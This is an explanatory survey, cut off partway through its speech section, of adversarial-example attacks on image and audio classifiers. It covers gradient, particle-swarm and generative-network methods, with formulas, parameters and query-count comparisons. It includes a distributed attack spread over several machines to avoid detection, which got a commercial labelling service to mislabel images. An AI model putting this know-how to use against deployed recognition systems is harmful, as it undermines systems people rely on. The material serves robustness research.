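# Adversarial examples made with particle swarm optimisation and generative networks, and what they show about model robustness

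## Adversarial examples, swarm search and generative networks

An adversarial example is an input deliberately made so that a trained model gets it wrong but a person would not. In the usual example, every pixel in a photograph is changed by an amount too small to notice, and an image classifier that recognised the original mislabels the altered version, often with high confidence. Speech recognisers similarly fail on slightly altered recordings, and text classifiers on slightly altered sentences. Engineers care because people may try to make car cameras and face-recognition systems fail. Adversarial examples also raise the more basic question of how far a model that scores well on ordinary test data has learned what it seems to have learned.

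Most of the best-known attacks use the model's gradients to compute the change to the input, so they need access to its parameters. Particle swarm optimisation (PSO), a search by many cooperating candidates, needs only the model's outputs. A trained generative network can also produce adversarial inputs without the gradients of the model under attack, although its training sometimes uses them.

Particle swarm optimisation and generative networks were both developed for purposes other than attacking models. *Particle Swarm Optimization* (Kennedy and Eberhart, 1995) turned a simulation of flocking birds into a general search procedure. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" and reported that image classifiers were vulnerable to such inputs. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues,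 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN. The "adversarial" in that name refers to a contest between two networks during training, not to attacks.

### The optimisation problem

Random noise is a poor way to fool a classifier. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. The digits became hardly readable, but the classifier still got about half of them right. It got none right when the perturbations were computed to fool it, even though their standard deviation was only about 0.06. The direction of the change matters far more than its size, so making an adversarial example is a search problem.

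Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the problem in a general form. Let $x$ be the original input with $n$ coordinates, $\delta$ the perturbation (the change added to it), and $C$ the function that gives the class the model assigns. The attacker wants to

$$\text{minimise } D(x, x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta)=t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

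where $D$ is some measure of distance and $t$ is a wrong class that the attacker has picked. The last condition keeps the result a valid image. This is a targeted attack. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer, so the condition becomes $C(x+\delta) \neq y$, with $y$ the correct class. That is easier to satisfy, though not always worth much. In speech recognition, as Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, point out, getting a system to misspell one word of a transcript does little for an attacker.

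Many attacks instead fix the largest distance allowed, usually written $\epsilon$, and look for the most damaging input within it. The result is an attack success rate, the share of attempted inputs on which the attack reaches its goal within its limits, whereas the first form gives an average distance. Neither figure can be converted into the other. A success rate is almost meaningless without a stated limit, because an attacker with no limit could replace the photograph with a different one.

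Two distances dominate work on images:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

L2 is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and L∞ is the largest change to any one coordinate. They can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. On a 784-pixel MNIST digit with pixel values from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 2.8. Changing a single pixel by 0.9 gives 0.9 on both measures, which is larger than the first change by L∞ but smaller by L2. Papers also use different pixel scales. A limit of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale is about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale.

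Carlini and Wagner measure an audio perturbation by comparing its peak loudness with that of the recording, in decibels. The perturbations in their first attack averaged −31 dB, which they liken to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. Other speech papers report the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the power of the original sound relative to the added noise, so a higher SNR means a fainter perturbation.

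The definition of an adversarial example depends on human perception, but these formulas use distance as a stand-in for whether a person would notice the change. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly. Some attacks drop the distance measure altogether and produce unrestricted adversarial examples, which fool the model and look or sound right to a person but need not be close to any original input.

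### Attacks that use the gradient

A model's loss measures how wrong its output is, and training reduces it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for every pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Anyone who has the model's parameters can compute this gradient in about the time of one forward and one backward pass. Three attacks that use it are the standard baselines for nearly all others.

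The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $y$ the correct class. Every pixel moves by exactly $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The method uses only the sign of the gradient $g$ because a small change $\delta$ raises the loss by roughly $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$. If no $\delta_i$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in size, that sum is largest when each one equals $\epsilon$ times the sign of $g_i$. Since each pixel's change raises the loss, many tiny changes add up to a large increase. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, the method raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. An $\epsilon$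 of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change the answer that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, gave for a photograph. A targeted version uses the loss for the class the attacker wants and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

FGSM takes one step and assumes that the gradient stays the same along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each step is

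$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

with $L$ the loss and $\alpha$ the step size. The projection $\Pi$ returns the point to the allowed region. For an L∞ limit this just means clipping each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. The search usually starts from a random point inside the region, and the attacker can repeat it from many such points. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 starts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. They expected attackers with less information to do worse still.

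The same authors used PGD for defence. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them, and they wrote it as a problem with two levels:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches a set $S$ of allowed perturbations, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the examples the attack finds. Under the strongest attacks tested, the best networks trained this way kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

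The third yardstick goes back to the first form of the problem and looks for the smallest perturbation that works. The condition $C(x+\delta)=t$ is awkward, because the assigned class jumps from one value to another and gives a gradient method nothing to follow. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a penalty:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

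$Z(x')_i$ is the model's raw score for class $i$, before conversion to probabilities. So $f$ is the highest score among the other classes minus the target class's score, and it falls to zero when the two are equal. Raising $\kappa$ above zero requires the target class to win by a wider margin. The constant $c$ sets the trade-off between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed, and the attack finds a good value by binary search. A change of variable, $x+\delta = \frac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$, keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 for any $w$. The attack is slow. Tests of its design used 20 values of $c$ per image and 10,000 gradient steps for each value.

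The Carlini-Wagner attack became known for defeating defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It succeeded on every image, so a model that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to a stronger one.

### What the attacker can see

The target model is the model under attack, and a query consists of sending it one input and reading the output. Attackers' access to the target model varies widely, so attacks on the same model may involve very different problems.

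- With the parameters in hand, the attacker can compute gradients. This is a white-box attack. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls the assumption very strong, and justifies it as a test against the worst case.
- A score-based attacker sees the model's confidence for each class, and nothing of its inside.
- A decision-based attacker sees only the final label, or for speech the final transcript.
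- An attacker may also work on a surrogate model, one that he or she owns, and hope that the result fools the target too. Success of this kind is called transfer.

All of these except white-box attacks are black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees at most the target model's outputs. NIST also recognises intermediate cases, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. Classifications differ somewhat between papers too. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) treats transfer attacks as a separate category, whereas *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) classes them as decision-based.

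Scores help a search far more than labels do. Suppose a small change to an image lowers a classifier's score for "cat" from 0.62 to 0.58. A score-based attacker can tell that the change helped, but a decision-based attacker sees only the label "cat" both times and learns almost nothing. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack gets around this by starting with an input that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moving it gradually towards the original image while the answer stays wrong. It measures progress by the remaining distance to the original image instead of by a score.

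Adversarial examples transfer because different models share some of their mistakes. In the MNIST experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, transfer occurred but was unreliable. Examples made against one small network fooled a second network of a different size 20.3% of the time, but examples made against the second fooled the first only 6.6% of the time. Random noise about one and a half times as large as the perturbations made against the first network never fooled the second, and noise more than four times as large fooled it only 5% of the time.

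Black-box attacks are realistic for most deployed systems, since outsiders can usually send inputs and read answers but cannot download the parameters. They are also useful for testing defences, because a defence can make gradients useless, for example by adding a non-differentiable step, without removing the adversarial examples. Brendel and colleagues argued for decision-based attacks partly for this reason.

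### Particle swarm optimisation

Particle swarm optimisation (PSO) searches for the point that maximises a number called the fitness. In an attack, the fitness typically combines the drop in the model's confidence in the right answer with a penalty for the size of the change to the input. PSO doesn't use derivatives, so an attacker can run it against a model on someone else's server using only the scores the server returns.

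Each particle is one candidate solution, for example one altered version of the image. It has a position $x_i$, a velocity $v_i$, and a record $p_i$ of the best position it has visited. The swarm as a whole keeps the best position that any particle has found, $g$. In each round the program scores every particle, updates the records, and moves the particles by

$$v_i \leftarrow w\,v_i + c_p r_p (p_i - x_i) + c_g r_g (g - x_i)$$
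$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + v_i$$

The inertia weight $w$ sets how much of the old velocity is kept. The weights $c_p$ and $c_g$ set the pull towards the particle's own best and towards the swarm's best. The program draws new random values of $r_p$ and $r_g$ between 0 and 1, ideally for each coordinate. The subscripts here are p and g because numbered subscripts differ between papers. Poli, Kennedy and Blackwell (2007), in *Particle swarm optimization*, use 1 for the particle's own best, while Mosli, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *They Might Not Be Giants*, use it for the swarm's best.

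One coordinate is enough to see the rule at work. Take a pixel at 0.40 with velocity 0.02. The particle's own best position has 0.43 there and the swarm's best has 0.50. Let $w = 0.7$, $c_p = c_g = 1.5$, $r_p = 0.5$ and $r_g = 0.4$. Then

$$v = 0.7(0.02) + 1.5(0.5)(0.03) + 1.5(0.4)(0.10) = 0.014 + 0.0225 + 0.060 = 0.0965$$

and the new position is 0.4965. Most of the movement comes from the swarm's best, simply because it lies further away. If the pixel's original value was 0.40 and the attacker allows an L∞ change of 0.05, clipping brings the new position back to 0.45.

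(A swarm best of 0.50 presupposes an attack that scores particles before it applies the limit. Mosli and colleagues clip every new position, so their swarm's best could be no higher than 0.45. The velocity would then be 0.0665 and the position 0.4665, which clips to 0.45 again.)

Kennedy and Eberhart's original rule had no inertia weight and a factor of 2 on both pulls. They likened the particle's own best position to autobiographical memory and the swarm's best to public knowledge. Too much weight on the particle's own best left particles wandering alone, and too much on the swarm's best made the whole swarm rush to the first fairly good position. The factor of 2 later caused problems because speeds could grow without control. Poli and colleagues report that an inertia weight of about 0.73 and a factor of about 1.5 on each pull let the swarm settle, and that swarms of 20 to 50 particles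 are common.

PSO is not guaranteed to find the best point, but attackers can often accept this because any input within the limit that causes the model to make an error will do. The drawback is the number of queries. Scoring a particle requires one query to the target model, so 30 particles over 100 rounds use 3,000 queries.

### Generative adversarial networks

A GAN consists of a generator $G$ and a discriminator $D$. The generator takes a list of random numbers $z$ and turns it into a piece of data, say an image. The discriminator takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real collection and not from the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two to counterfeiters and police, each improving because the other does. Formally, training plays the game

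$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

where $x$ runs over real data. The first term is high when the discriminator gives real images a probability near 1, and the second when it gives generated ones a probability near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the sum. The generator affects only the second term, and training adjusts it to lower that term. A discriminator that gives 0.9 to every real image and 0.1 to every fake scores about −0.21. If the fakes become statistically identical to real data, the best it can do is answer one half every time, and the value drops to $-\log 4$, about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the ideal end of the game.

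In practice, training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the generator, which *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes does not solve the game exactly. Early in training, the discriminator rejects the fakes with such high confidence that the generator gets almost no gradient, so the generator is often trained to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead. The generator can also collapse, producing nearly the same output for many different $z$.

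The space of possible lists $z$ is the latent space. After training, nearby points in it tend to give similar outputs. In a model of handwritten digits, moving in a straight line from one point to another gradually changes one digit into another. The latent space is attractive to an attacker because of this smoothness, and also because it usually has far fewer coordinates than an image has pixels and nearly every point in it gives something that resembles real data, unlike a random setting of the pixels.

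Attacks use generators in two ways. In the first, the generator outputs a perturbation. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) give the generator an original image $x$ instead of random numbers, then add its output to the image to get $x + G(x)$. The attacker can still keep the change within an L2 or L∞ limit. After training, each new image needs only one run of the generator. They call their main setting "semi-whitebox" because training uses the target model's gradients but the attack afterwards does not.

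In the second, the generator outputs a whole input, $G(z)$, and the attacker searches the latent space for a $z$ whose output the target model misclassifies. There may be no original image to measure a distance limit from, in which case the result is called an unrestricted adversarial example. The correct label is then uncertain. An altered photograph of a cat keeps the photograph's label, but a generated image has no original to take a label from, and passing the discriminator shows only that it resembles the training data. Unless people confirm that the image shows a cat, the target model's label of "dog" may be correct.

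## Particle swarms against image classifiers

AdversarialPSO is an attack on image classifiers in which each particle is an altered copy of one photograph. Mosli and colleagues published it in 2019, and a revised version appeared at the security conference ESORICS in 2020. Both abstracts describe an attacker who observes the labels the target model returns, but the attack is score-based because it needs confidence scores to compute fitness. Its main claimed advantage in 2019 was that it needed far fewer queries than earlier attacks, which is probably true for one of those attacks and doubtful for another.

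### How AdversarialPSO works

Each particle starts as the original image with a random subset of its coordinates changed. The change rate sets the fraction of coordinates in that subset. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 coordinates, so a change rate of 0.05 alters about 154 of them. A higher rate spreads the swarm over more of the search space but starts it further from the original image.

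The program then queries the target model once per particle and computes

$$\text{Fitness} = |p_0 - p_1| - \frac{c}{n}\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

where $p_0$ is the model's confidence in the original label for the unaltered image $x$, $p_1$ is its confidence in that label for the altered image $x'$, and $c$ is a weight. In a targeted attack both confidences refer to the class the attacker wants, and the fitness rewards a rise. (Read literally, the absolute value would also reward an untargeted attack for making the model more sure of the right answer. The accompanying text makes clear that only a drop should count.)

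The second term, meant to keep the changes small, may have little effect. Mosli and colleagues do not define $n$. If it is the number of coordinates and $c$ is 1, as in their main experiments, an L2 distance of 1.4 on CIFAR-10 adds a penalty of only about 0.0005. A fall in confidence from 0.6200 to 0.6195 would offset it. Suryanto, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Black-Box Adversarial Attack Based on Multi-Group Particle Swarm Optimization*, tried the penalty and dropped it. They found that it slowed the search and lowered the success rate unless they tuned it finely, and they thought the changes in the published images were still clearly visible.

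AdversarialPSO differs most from standard PSO in how it moves the particles. It computes the velocity in the usual way but uses only its sign. In the earlier example, standard PSO would move a pixel at 0.40 with a new velocity of 0.0965 to 0.4965. Because the velocity is positive, AdversarialPSO instead raises the pixel by a fixed step size times a random number between 0 and 1. With the CIFAR-10 step size of 0.05 and a random draw of 0.6, the pixel moves to 0.43, just as it would with a velocity of 0.001.

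In standard PSO, a particle takes large steps when it is far from the best positions and smaller ones as it gets close, which is how the swarm settles. In this attack, the step size does not depend on the distance. This makes it a bit like FGSM, except that the direction comes from the swarm's past successes instead of the gradient. It also means that the weights on the pulls towards the particle's own best position and the swarm's best matter only where the two pulls differ in direction, and there the particle tends to move towards the more distant position. Mosli and colleagues noticed that this favours the swarm's best early on and the particle's own best later. They got better results on CIFAR-10 by starting with a strong pull towards the particle's own best, then weakening it while strengthening the pull towards the swarm's best.

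After every move, the program clips each coordinate to within a bound $B$ of its original value and to the valid range from 0 to 1. Three additions help the search and require little extra work. In each round, the program returns one randomly chosen particle to the original image and moves it a single step towards the swarm's best position, in case an adversarial example lies that close. It also tests the centre of the swarm, and occasionally mutates a particle by shifting a random subset of its coordinates in a random direction.

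If the best fitness has not improved for five rounds, the program doubles both the step size and $B$. It stops after 20 rounds without progress. On CIFAR-10, $B$ starts at 0.05, and three doublings bring it to 0.4. On MNIST it starts at 0.5, so a single doubling removes the limit. AdversarialPSO's success rates therefore do not measure success within a fixed L∞ limit, and only the average L2 distance indicates how much the images changed.

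The last stage, reduction, removes changes that the attack did not need. The program goes through the altered coordinates one at a time, halves the difference from the original, and queries the model to check whether the answer is still wrong. If the model returns the right label, the program undoes the last change and stops. Large steps earlier in the attack add less to the final distance from the original because this stage can reverse some of the excess. It uses roughly one query per coordinate. Mosli and colleagues found that they could save almost a third of the queries by first trying to delete each change, restoring only those that the attack needed, and then halving the changes that remained.

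### SWISS

The 2019 paper contains a second attack, Swarms with Individual Search Spaces (SWISS), which tries to locate the parts of an image that determine the classifier's output. Each particle searches only its own run of consecutive coordinates. The run's length is random, up to twice what each particle would get if the coordinates were split equally. With three particles on a CIFAR-10 image, one run can cover up to 2,048 of the 3,072 coordinates.

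Each particle pushes the values in its run to the edge of the allowed range, and the program queries the classifier to check whether the image has become adversarial. The program keeps the runs that worked, restores all other values to the original, and divides the kept coordinates among the particles again. It repeats this until it can narrow the area no further, then applies the reduction stage. With two particles, the narrowing is close to a binary search. Mosli and colleagues advise against starting with only two, because both halves may contain something important, in which case the search keeps returning both.

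Earlier methods for finding important pixels used the model's gradients, so a method that needs only queries would be useful for inspecting models as well as attacking them. But setting a block of pixels to an extreme value removes what was there and also adds a conspicuous new pattern, and either could change the label. SWISS therefore finds regions where a drastic change is enough to cause an error, but the classifier may not have relied on those regions in the original photograph.

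### Results and swarm size

Mosli and colleagues attacked the same MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers that earlier papers had used. For the untargeted attack, they ran AdversarialPSO with 10 particles on the first 1,000 test images that each classifier got right. For the targeted attack, they took 111 images and aimed each at all nine wrong classes, for 999 attempts. They also ran the untargeted attack on Inception-v3, a large image classifier. This test used 20 particles and 150 images from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

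The main competing attack was ZOO, which estimates the target model's gradients from its outputs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues had introduced it two years earlier in *ZOO* (2017). The untargeted results were as follows.

| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Average L2 | Average queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | AdversarialPSO | 96.3% | 4.14 | 593 |
| MNIST | SWISS | 100% | 3.43 | 3,043 |
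| MNIST | ZOO | 100% | 1.50 | 384,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | AdversarialPSO | 99.6% | 1.41 | 1,224 |
| CIFAR-10 | SWISS | 99.8% | 2.32 | 2,457 |
| CIFAR-10 | ZOO | 100% | 0.20 | 128,000 |
| ImageNet | AdversarialPSO | 82.0% | 3.83 | 2,833 |
| ImageNet | SWISS | 70.7% | 4.93 | 8,429 |
| ImageNet | ZOO | 88.9% | 1.20 | 1,280,000 |

AdversarialPSO ran on a laptop processor, moving one particle at a time, and took about four seconds per image on MNIST, eight on CIFAR-10 and five minutes on ImageNet.

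An L2 distance of 4.14 on MNIST is equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.15, which is not tiny. On CIFAR-10, a distance of 1.41 is equivalent to changing every coordinate by about 0.025, or six to seven steps on the 0-to-255 scale, although AdversarialPSO tends to change fewer coordinates by larger amounts. Mosli and colleagues judged that the altered images did not look suspicious to someone who had not seen the originals. Suryanto and colleagues looked at the same published figures and disagreed. Neither group asked independent viewers.

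Targeted attacks did considerably worse than untargeted ones. AdversarialPSO succeeded in 72.6% of attempts on MNIST, with an average of 1,882 queries, and in 72.0% on CIFAR-10, with an average of 6,512. SWISS succeeded in only 19.4% and 31.9%, and averaged more than 45,000 queries on CIFAR-10. This is unsurprising, because overwriting part of an image can remove the evidence for the right class but seldom creates evidence for one particular wrong class.

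A separate test on 100 random CIFAR-10 images shows how strongly the number of particles affects the results. For this test, Mosli and colleagues switched off the reduction stage and the doubling rule, so the L∞ limit stayed fixed. All rows below use a change rate of 0.1.

| Particles | L∞ limit | Success rate | Average L2 | Average queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.15 | 63% | 2.57 | 215 |
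| 50 | 0.15 | 90% | 2.42 | 912 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 96% | 2.40 | 1,618 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 90% | 1.72 | 2,184 |
| 100 | 0.075 | 83% | 1.30 | 2,764 |

Increasing the swarm from 10 to 100 particles raised the number of queries only about 7.5 times, because the larger swarm needed fewer rounds (roughly 16 instead of 21). The attack also succeeded more often with 100 particles and half the allowed change to the image than with 10 particles and the full allowance.

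In the first row, 10 particles with a fixed limit of 0.15 failed on 37 of 100 images. In the main experiment, 10 particles failed on only 4 of 1,000, although the limit started at 0.05. Most of the improvement probably comes from letting the limit grow, though the two runs also differ in other settings.

### How well the query comparison holds up

ZOO gets the gradient by brute force. It raises one coordinate by a very small amount $h$, queries the model, lowers the coordinate by the same amount and queries again. The slope of the function $f$ that the attacker wants to improve is then approximately

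$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

where $e_i$ is a vector with 1 in coordinate $i$ and 0 everywhere else. This is the method of finite differences. It costs two queries per coordinate, and an Inception-v3 input has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 coordinates, so a single full gradient takes 536,406 queries. At 20 milliseconds per query, that is about three hours for one step of gradient descent.

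Chen and colleagues avoid most of this computation by estimating the gradient for a small batch of coordinates, updating those, and moving on to another batch. For large images, they also search over a perturbation with fewer coordinates, refine it in stages, and sample the important pixels more often. In their experiments, the attack performed nearly as well as the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack, even though it uses only inputs and confidence scores.

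If the results are taken at face value, AdversarialPSO used about 650 times fewer queries than ZOO on MNIST, 105 times fewer on CIFAR-10 and 450 times fewer on ImageNet. Its L2 distances were about 2.8, 7 and 3.2 times ZOO's, respectively.

Mosli and colleagues calculated the ZOO query figures, rather than counting queries, by multiplying the number of iterations that Chen and colleagues had reported by the number of gradient evaluations in each. As a result, ZOO is listed at 128,000 queries on CIFAR-10 for both targeted and untargeted attacks, even though targeted attacks are harder, and at three times as many on MNIST, whose images have only a quarter as many coordinates. These figures are query budgets. ZOO may well have found a working adversarial example long before reaching its budget, then used the remaining queries to make the change smaller. AdversarialPSO, by contrast, stops searching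 when its fitness passes a threshold. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many queries ZOO would need to reach an L2 distance of 1.41, or how close the swarm could get to 0.20 with 128,000 queries.

I still expect a large gap. *FP-ZOO*, which describes a later attack of the same family, supports the order of magnitude, as it also says that ZOO may need hundreds of thousands of queries to the model. An attacker who pays per query, or who worries about someone noticing the traffic, would have good reason to accept a more visible change in exchange for fewer queries.

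The other baseline was a black-box form of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which trains a surrogate model on the target model's outputs and relies on adversarial examples transferring from the surrogate to the target. The comparison lists 4,650 queries for this attack, against 593 and 1,224 for the swarm. But the attacker makes those 4,650 queries only once, to train the surrogate, so attacking 1,000 images takes fewer than five queries per image. The surrogate attack's main weakness is its low success rate, which was 33.3% on MNIST and 25.3% on CIFAR-10 for untargeted attacks.

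Of the attacks compared, *GenAttack* (2018) is the most similar to AdversarialPSO. Both keep a population of altered images and score them by querying the model, but *GenAttack* searches with a genetic algorithm. In each round, it selects the best-scoring images, combines pairs of them into new ones, and adds small random mutations.

Mosli and colleagues measured GenAttack's performance by running its published code. GenAttack succeeded on 94.5% of MNIST images with 1,801 queries, on 98.1% of CIFAR-10 images with 1,360, and on 74.7% of ImageNet images with 8,590. AdversarialPSO used about a third as many queries on MNIST and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it used 10% fewer, with an L2 distance about 4% larger. Mosli and colleagues capped GenAttack at 30,000 queries per ImageNet image, which they considered more realistic. GenAttack's developers recommend a much higher cap and report 100% success with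 an average of 11,081 queries.

This comparison may mix targeted and untargeted attacks. *GenAttack* presents its method as a targeted attack, but the AdversarialPSO figures beside it come from the untargeted attack, and Mosli and colleagues do not state which goal they gave GenAttack. If GenAttack had to reach a chosen class, the fair comparison on CIFAR-10 is with AdversarialPSO's targeted attack, which did clearly worse, with 72.0% success and 6,512 queries against GenAttack's 98.1% and 1,360. The evidence that PSO beats a genetic algorithm at this task is therefore weak.

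### The ESORICS version and other swarms

The paper's 2019 title included the words "with Fewer Queries". Mosli and colleagues removed them from the 2020 version, and its abstract claims only query numbers "comparable to prior work". The emphasis is instead on the attacker's flexibility to choose between fewer queries and less visible changes. The abstract doesn't mention SWISS.

The program now divides the image into blocks and gives each particle a different set to change. It adds the velocity to the position in the standard way. In every round, each particle also gets new blocks and its own directions in which to push them, and the blocks become finer as the search goes on. If a move makes the fitness negative, the program tries the opposite direction, which usually helps.

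Success rates became 98.5% on MNIST, 94.9% on CIFAR-10 and 96.9% on ImageNet. The rise on ImageNet, from 82.0%, is the most striking change, and the blocks are a plausible reason for it. Twenty particles can't explore 268,203 coordinates separately in a few thousand queries, but they can test a modest number of blocks. ZOO and GenAttack reduce the number of dimensions for the same reason, and running a swarm in a generator's latent space is attractive for that reason too. On CIFAR-10, where the images are small, the success rate fell by almost five points. People who want to try the attack may well find the older version, because MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.pso_attack* cites the 2019 paper as the basis of its implementation.

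Suryanto and colleagues thought that the 2019 attack failed mainly because the swarm got stuck at a fairly good position. They split the particles into two groups that share the swarm's best position. One group is pulled more strongly towards that position and the other towards each particle's own best. When the particles bunch together, the program scatters half of each group at random. The researchers also replaced the coordinate-by-coordinate reduction with a second swarm search, which minimises the L2 distance while keeping the classifier's answer wrong.

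This attack succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image, including in targeted attacks, when run from a single machine without that second search. The targeted attack on CIFAR-10 took 1,071 queries on average, compared with 6,512 for AdversarialPSO, but its average L2 distance was larger, at 3.63 compared with 2.93. Another PSO attack, in *Attacking Black-Box Image Classifiers with Particle Swarm Optimization* (2019), reached targeted success rates of up to 96.0%. The 72% in the original paper seems to be due to that paper's implementation, not to a general weakness of swarms in targeted attacks.

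The average query count on CIFAR-10 is also hard to interpret, because Suryanto and colleagues do not say whether it includes failed runs. The two-group attack starts with a tight L∞ limit and, after 500 rounds without success, starts again with a looser one. A failed run therefore uses at least 2,000 queries, since the smallest permitted swarm has four particles. The untargeted average was only 694, so either failed runs were rare or the average leaves them out. The ImageNet result is easier to interpret because the limit was fixed. With no coordinate changed by more than 0.05, the attack succeeded on 89 of 100 images, using 2,472 queries on average.

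They also spread the attack over several machines that share the swarm's best position, so each machine sends fewer queries and the attack is harder to detect. With this set-up they got Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, to label a traffic light and a cat as a tree. They adjusted the settings until the attack worked and give no success rate, so this proves only that such an attack is possible.

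### An earlier genetic attack and a label-only hybrid

Some months before AdversarialPSO, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *A Black-Box Attack on Neural Networks Based on Swarm Evolutionary Algorithm*, had published an attack that sounds like PSO but is a genetic algorithm. They left other kinds of swarm search for later work. Their program minimises

$$F = D(x, x') + M \cdot \text{loss}(x')$$

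where $D$ is the distance from the original and $M$ is a very large number. In an untargeted attack, the loss is the amount by which the right class still leads the others, and it is zero once the model is wrong. As long as the model is right, the second term swamps the first and the search cares only about fooling it. Afterwards only the distance is left to improve. This is a cleaner arrangement than AdversarialPSO's penalty, which applies from the start and may be too weak to matter.

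The attack succeeded on all the CIFAR-10 images tried, with an average L2 distance of 0.82 for untargeted attacks and 2.33 for targeted ones. It used a population of 200 over 200 rounds, which implies about 40,000 queries per image. That fits the general pattern that more queries allow smaller changes, although the classifier was different and only 77.8% accurate. Defensive distillation barely affected the success rate, which stayed at 99.9% or higher on CIFAR-10, but the attack had to make larger changes. Liu and colleagues suggest that the attack still succeeds because its search is random. A simpler explanation is that distillation hides gradients, which the attack doesn't use.

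All of these attacks need confidence scores, but a hybrid called PSO-BBA needs only labels. It first appeared in a conference paper, *Improved Adversarial Attack against Black-box Machine Learning Models*, and *A Distributed Biased Boundary Attack Method in Black-Box Attack* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes it in full. It builds on the biased Boundary Attack (BBA), which guides each step towards the original image by favouring smooth, low-frequency changes, concentrating on areas where the adversarial and original images still differ, and using a surrogate model's gradient as a guide.

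PSO-BBA runs five such searches at once and treats them as a swarm. The fitness is the L2 distance to the original image, which the attacker can compute without the target model, so the attacker queries the model only to check whether a new position is still adversarial. If it is not, the program replaces the swarm's move with an ordinary biased step.

On 100 ImageNet images, mainly with targeted attacks on Inception-v3, the hybrid needed 4,596 queries per successful attack, compared with 5,432 for BBA alone and more than 10,000 for the original Boundary Attack. Adding the swarm to BBA cut the number of queries by about 15%, so most of the improvement over the original method came from the biased steps. Xiang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the L2 distance was below 25.89, which equals a change of 0.05 to every coordinate if pixel values run from 0 to 1. This threshold is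 nearly seven times the average distance of AdversarialPSO's untargeted examples on ImageNet.

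## Particle swarms and other searches against speech recognition

*SirenAttack* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2020) uses a particle swarm to make speech and sound models misidentify or mistranscribe recordings. Du and colleagues tested one version, which also uses gradients to help the swarm, on a full speech-to-text system, and a black-box version on classifiers of spoken commands, speakers and background sounds. The black-box version usually succeeded, but it needs confidence scores, and most of its adversarial clips failed against commercial services. Occam, an attack published a year later, works on such services using only the transcript, but it needs 10,000 to 30,000 queries per clip.

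### Why audio is harder to search

A speech recording is a list of 16-bit values between −32,768 and 32,767, usually 16,000 for each second. Five seconds of speech gives the attacker 80,000 coordinates to change, compared with 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. The number of coordinates can't be the main reason audio is hard to attack, although Du and colleagues cite it as one. AdversarialPSO succeeded on most Inception-v3 images, which have 268,203 coordinates each, about as many as 17 seconds of speech.

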